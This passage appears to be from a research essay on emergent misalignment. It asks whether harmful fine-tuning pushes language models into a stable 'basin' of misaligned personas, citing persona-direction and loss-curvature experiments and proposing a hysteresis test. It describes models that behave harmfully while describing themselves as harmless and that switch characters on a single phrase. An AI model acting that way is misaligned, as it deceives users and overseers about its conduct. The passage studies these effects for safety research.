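In *Intrinsic Guardrails*, Aneja, Mittal and colleagues report evidence against a complete collapse. The arrangement of personality traits in activation space stayed very similar after harmful fine-tuning, and directions extracted from the original model still controlled the misaligned models. Costa and Vicente found a modest change in Qwen3-235B, where activations for different roles varied along about 10 percent fewer effective dimensions in the final layer. Both results would fit a model that can still play most of its characters, but less precisely.

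The evidence suggests related behaviours that depend on the training data and the prompt. A basin in weight space could still contain models with several characters. But the term "the harmful attractor" would then be misleading, because a model can behave harmfully while describing itself as harmless, or switch characters in response to a single phrase.

### What the metaphor adds

The best defence of the metaphor is that it leads people to ask how stable a model is, whether there is a threshold, and whether the model's past makes a difference. A list of traits leaves these questions out. It would describe two models identically if neither gave misaligned answers, yet one might become misaligned after ten bad examples and the other only after a thousand.

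Most measurements of stability have been made around well-behaved models. Besides the work on safety basins, Nadaf measured how steeply a behaviour-based loss rises as weights move away from the released Qwen model. The loss curved about seven times as strongly along the directions in which harmful fine-tuning had changed the weights as along random ones. Because this was measured around the aligned model, it is not evidence of a minimum at the harmful weights.

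In another of Nadaf's experiments, an edit failed to remove a misaligned model's behaviour. Nadaf edited the model's weights to remove the persona directions, then found about 97 percent of the persona's activity in the directions the edit was meant to clear. This resembles a return, but no training followed the edit, so nothing had moved the weights back.

Realigned models relearn misaligned behavior faster. A list of a model's traits would not capture this effect of its history, though the persona account can also explain it.

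Researchers have measured how much bad data or training it takes before a model becomes misaligned, but a basin also requires that the model stay misaligned when the share of bad data falls back below that threshold. Researchers could test this by taking a model that had become misaligned on insecure code alone and continuing its training with only half the data bad, less than the share at which misalignment appeared in OpenAI's experiments. If it stayed misaligned indefinitely while a fresh model with the same training stayed aligned, the same training process would have two stable outcomes, as in the one-weight example at tilts where both minima exist. If the two models instead became alike, the harmful character would depend on the current data and not on a basin that the model had fallen into.
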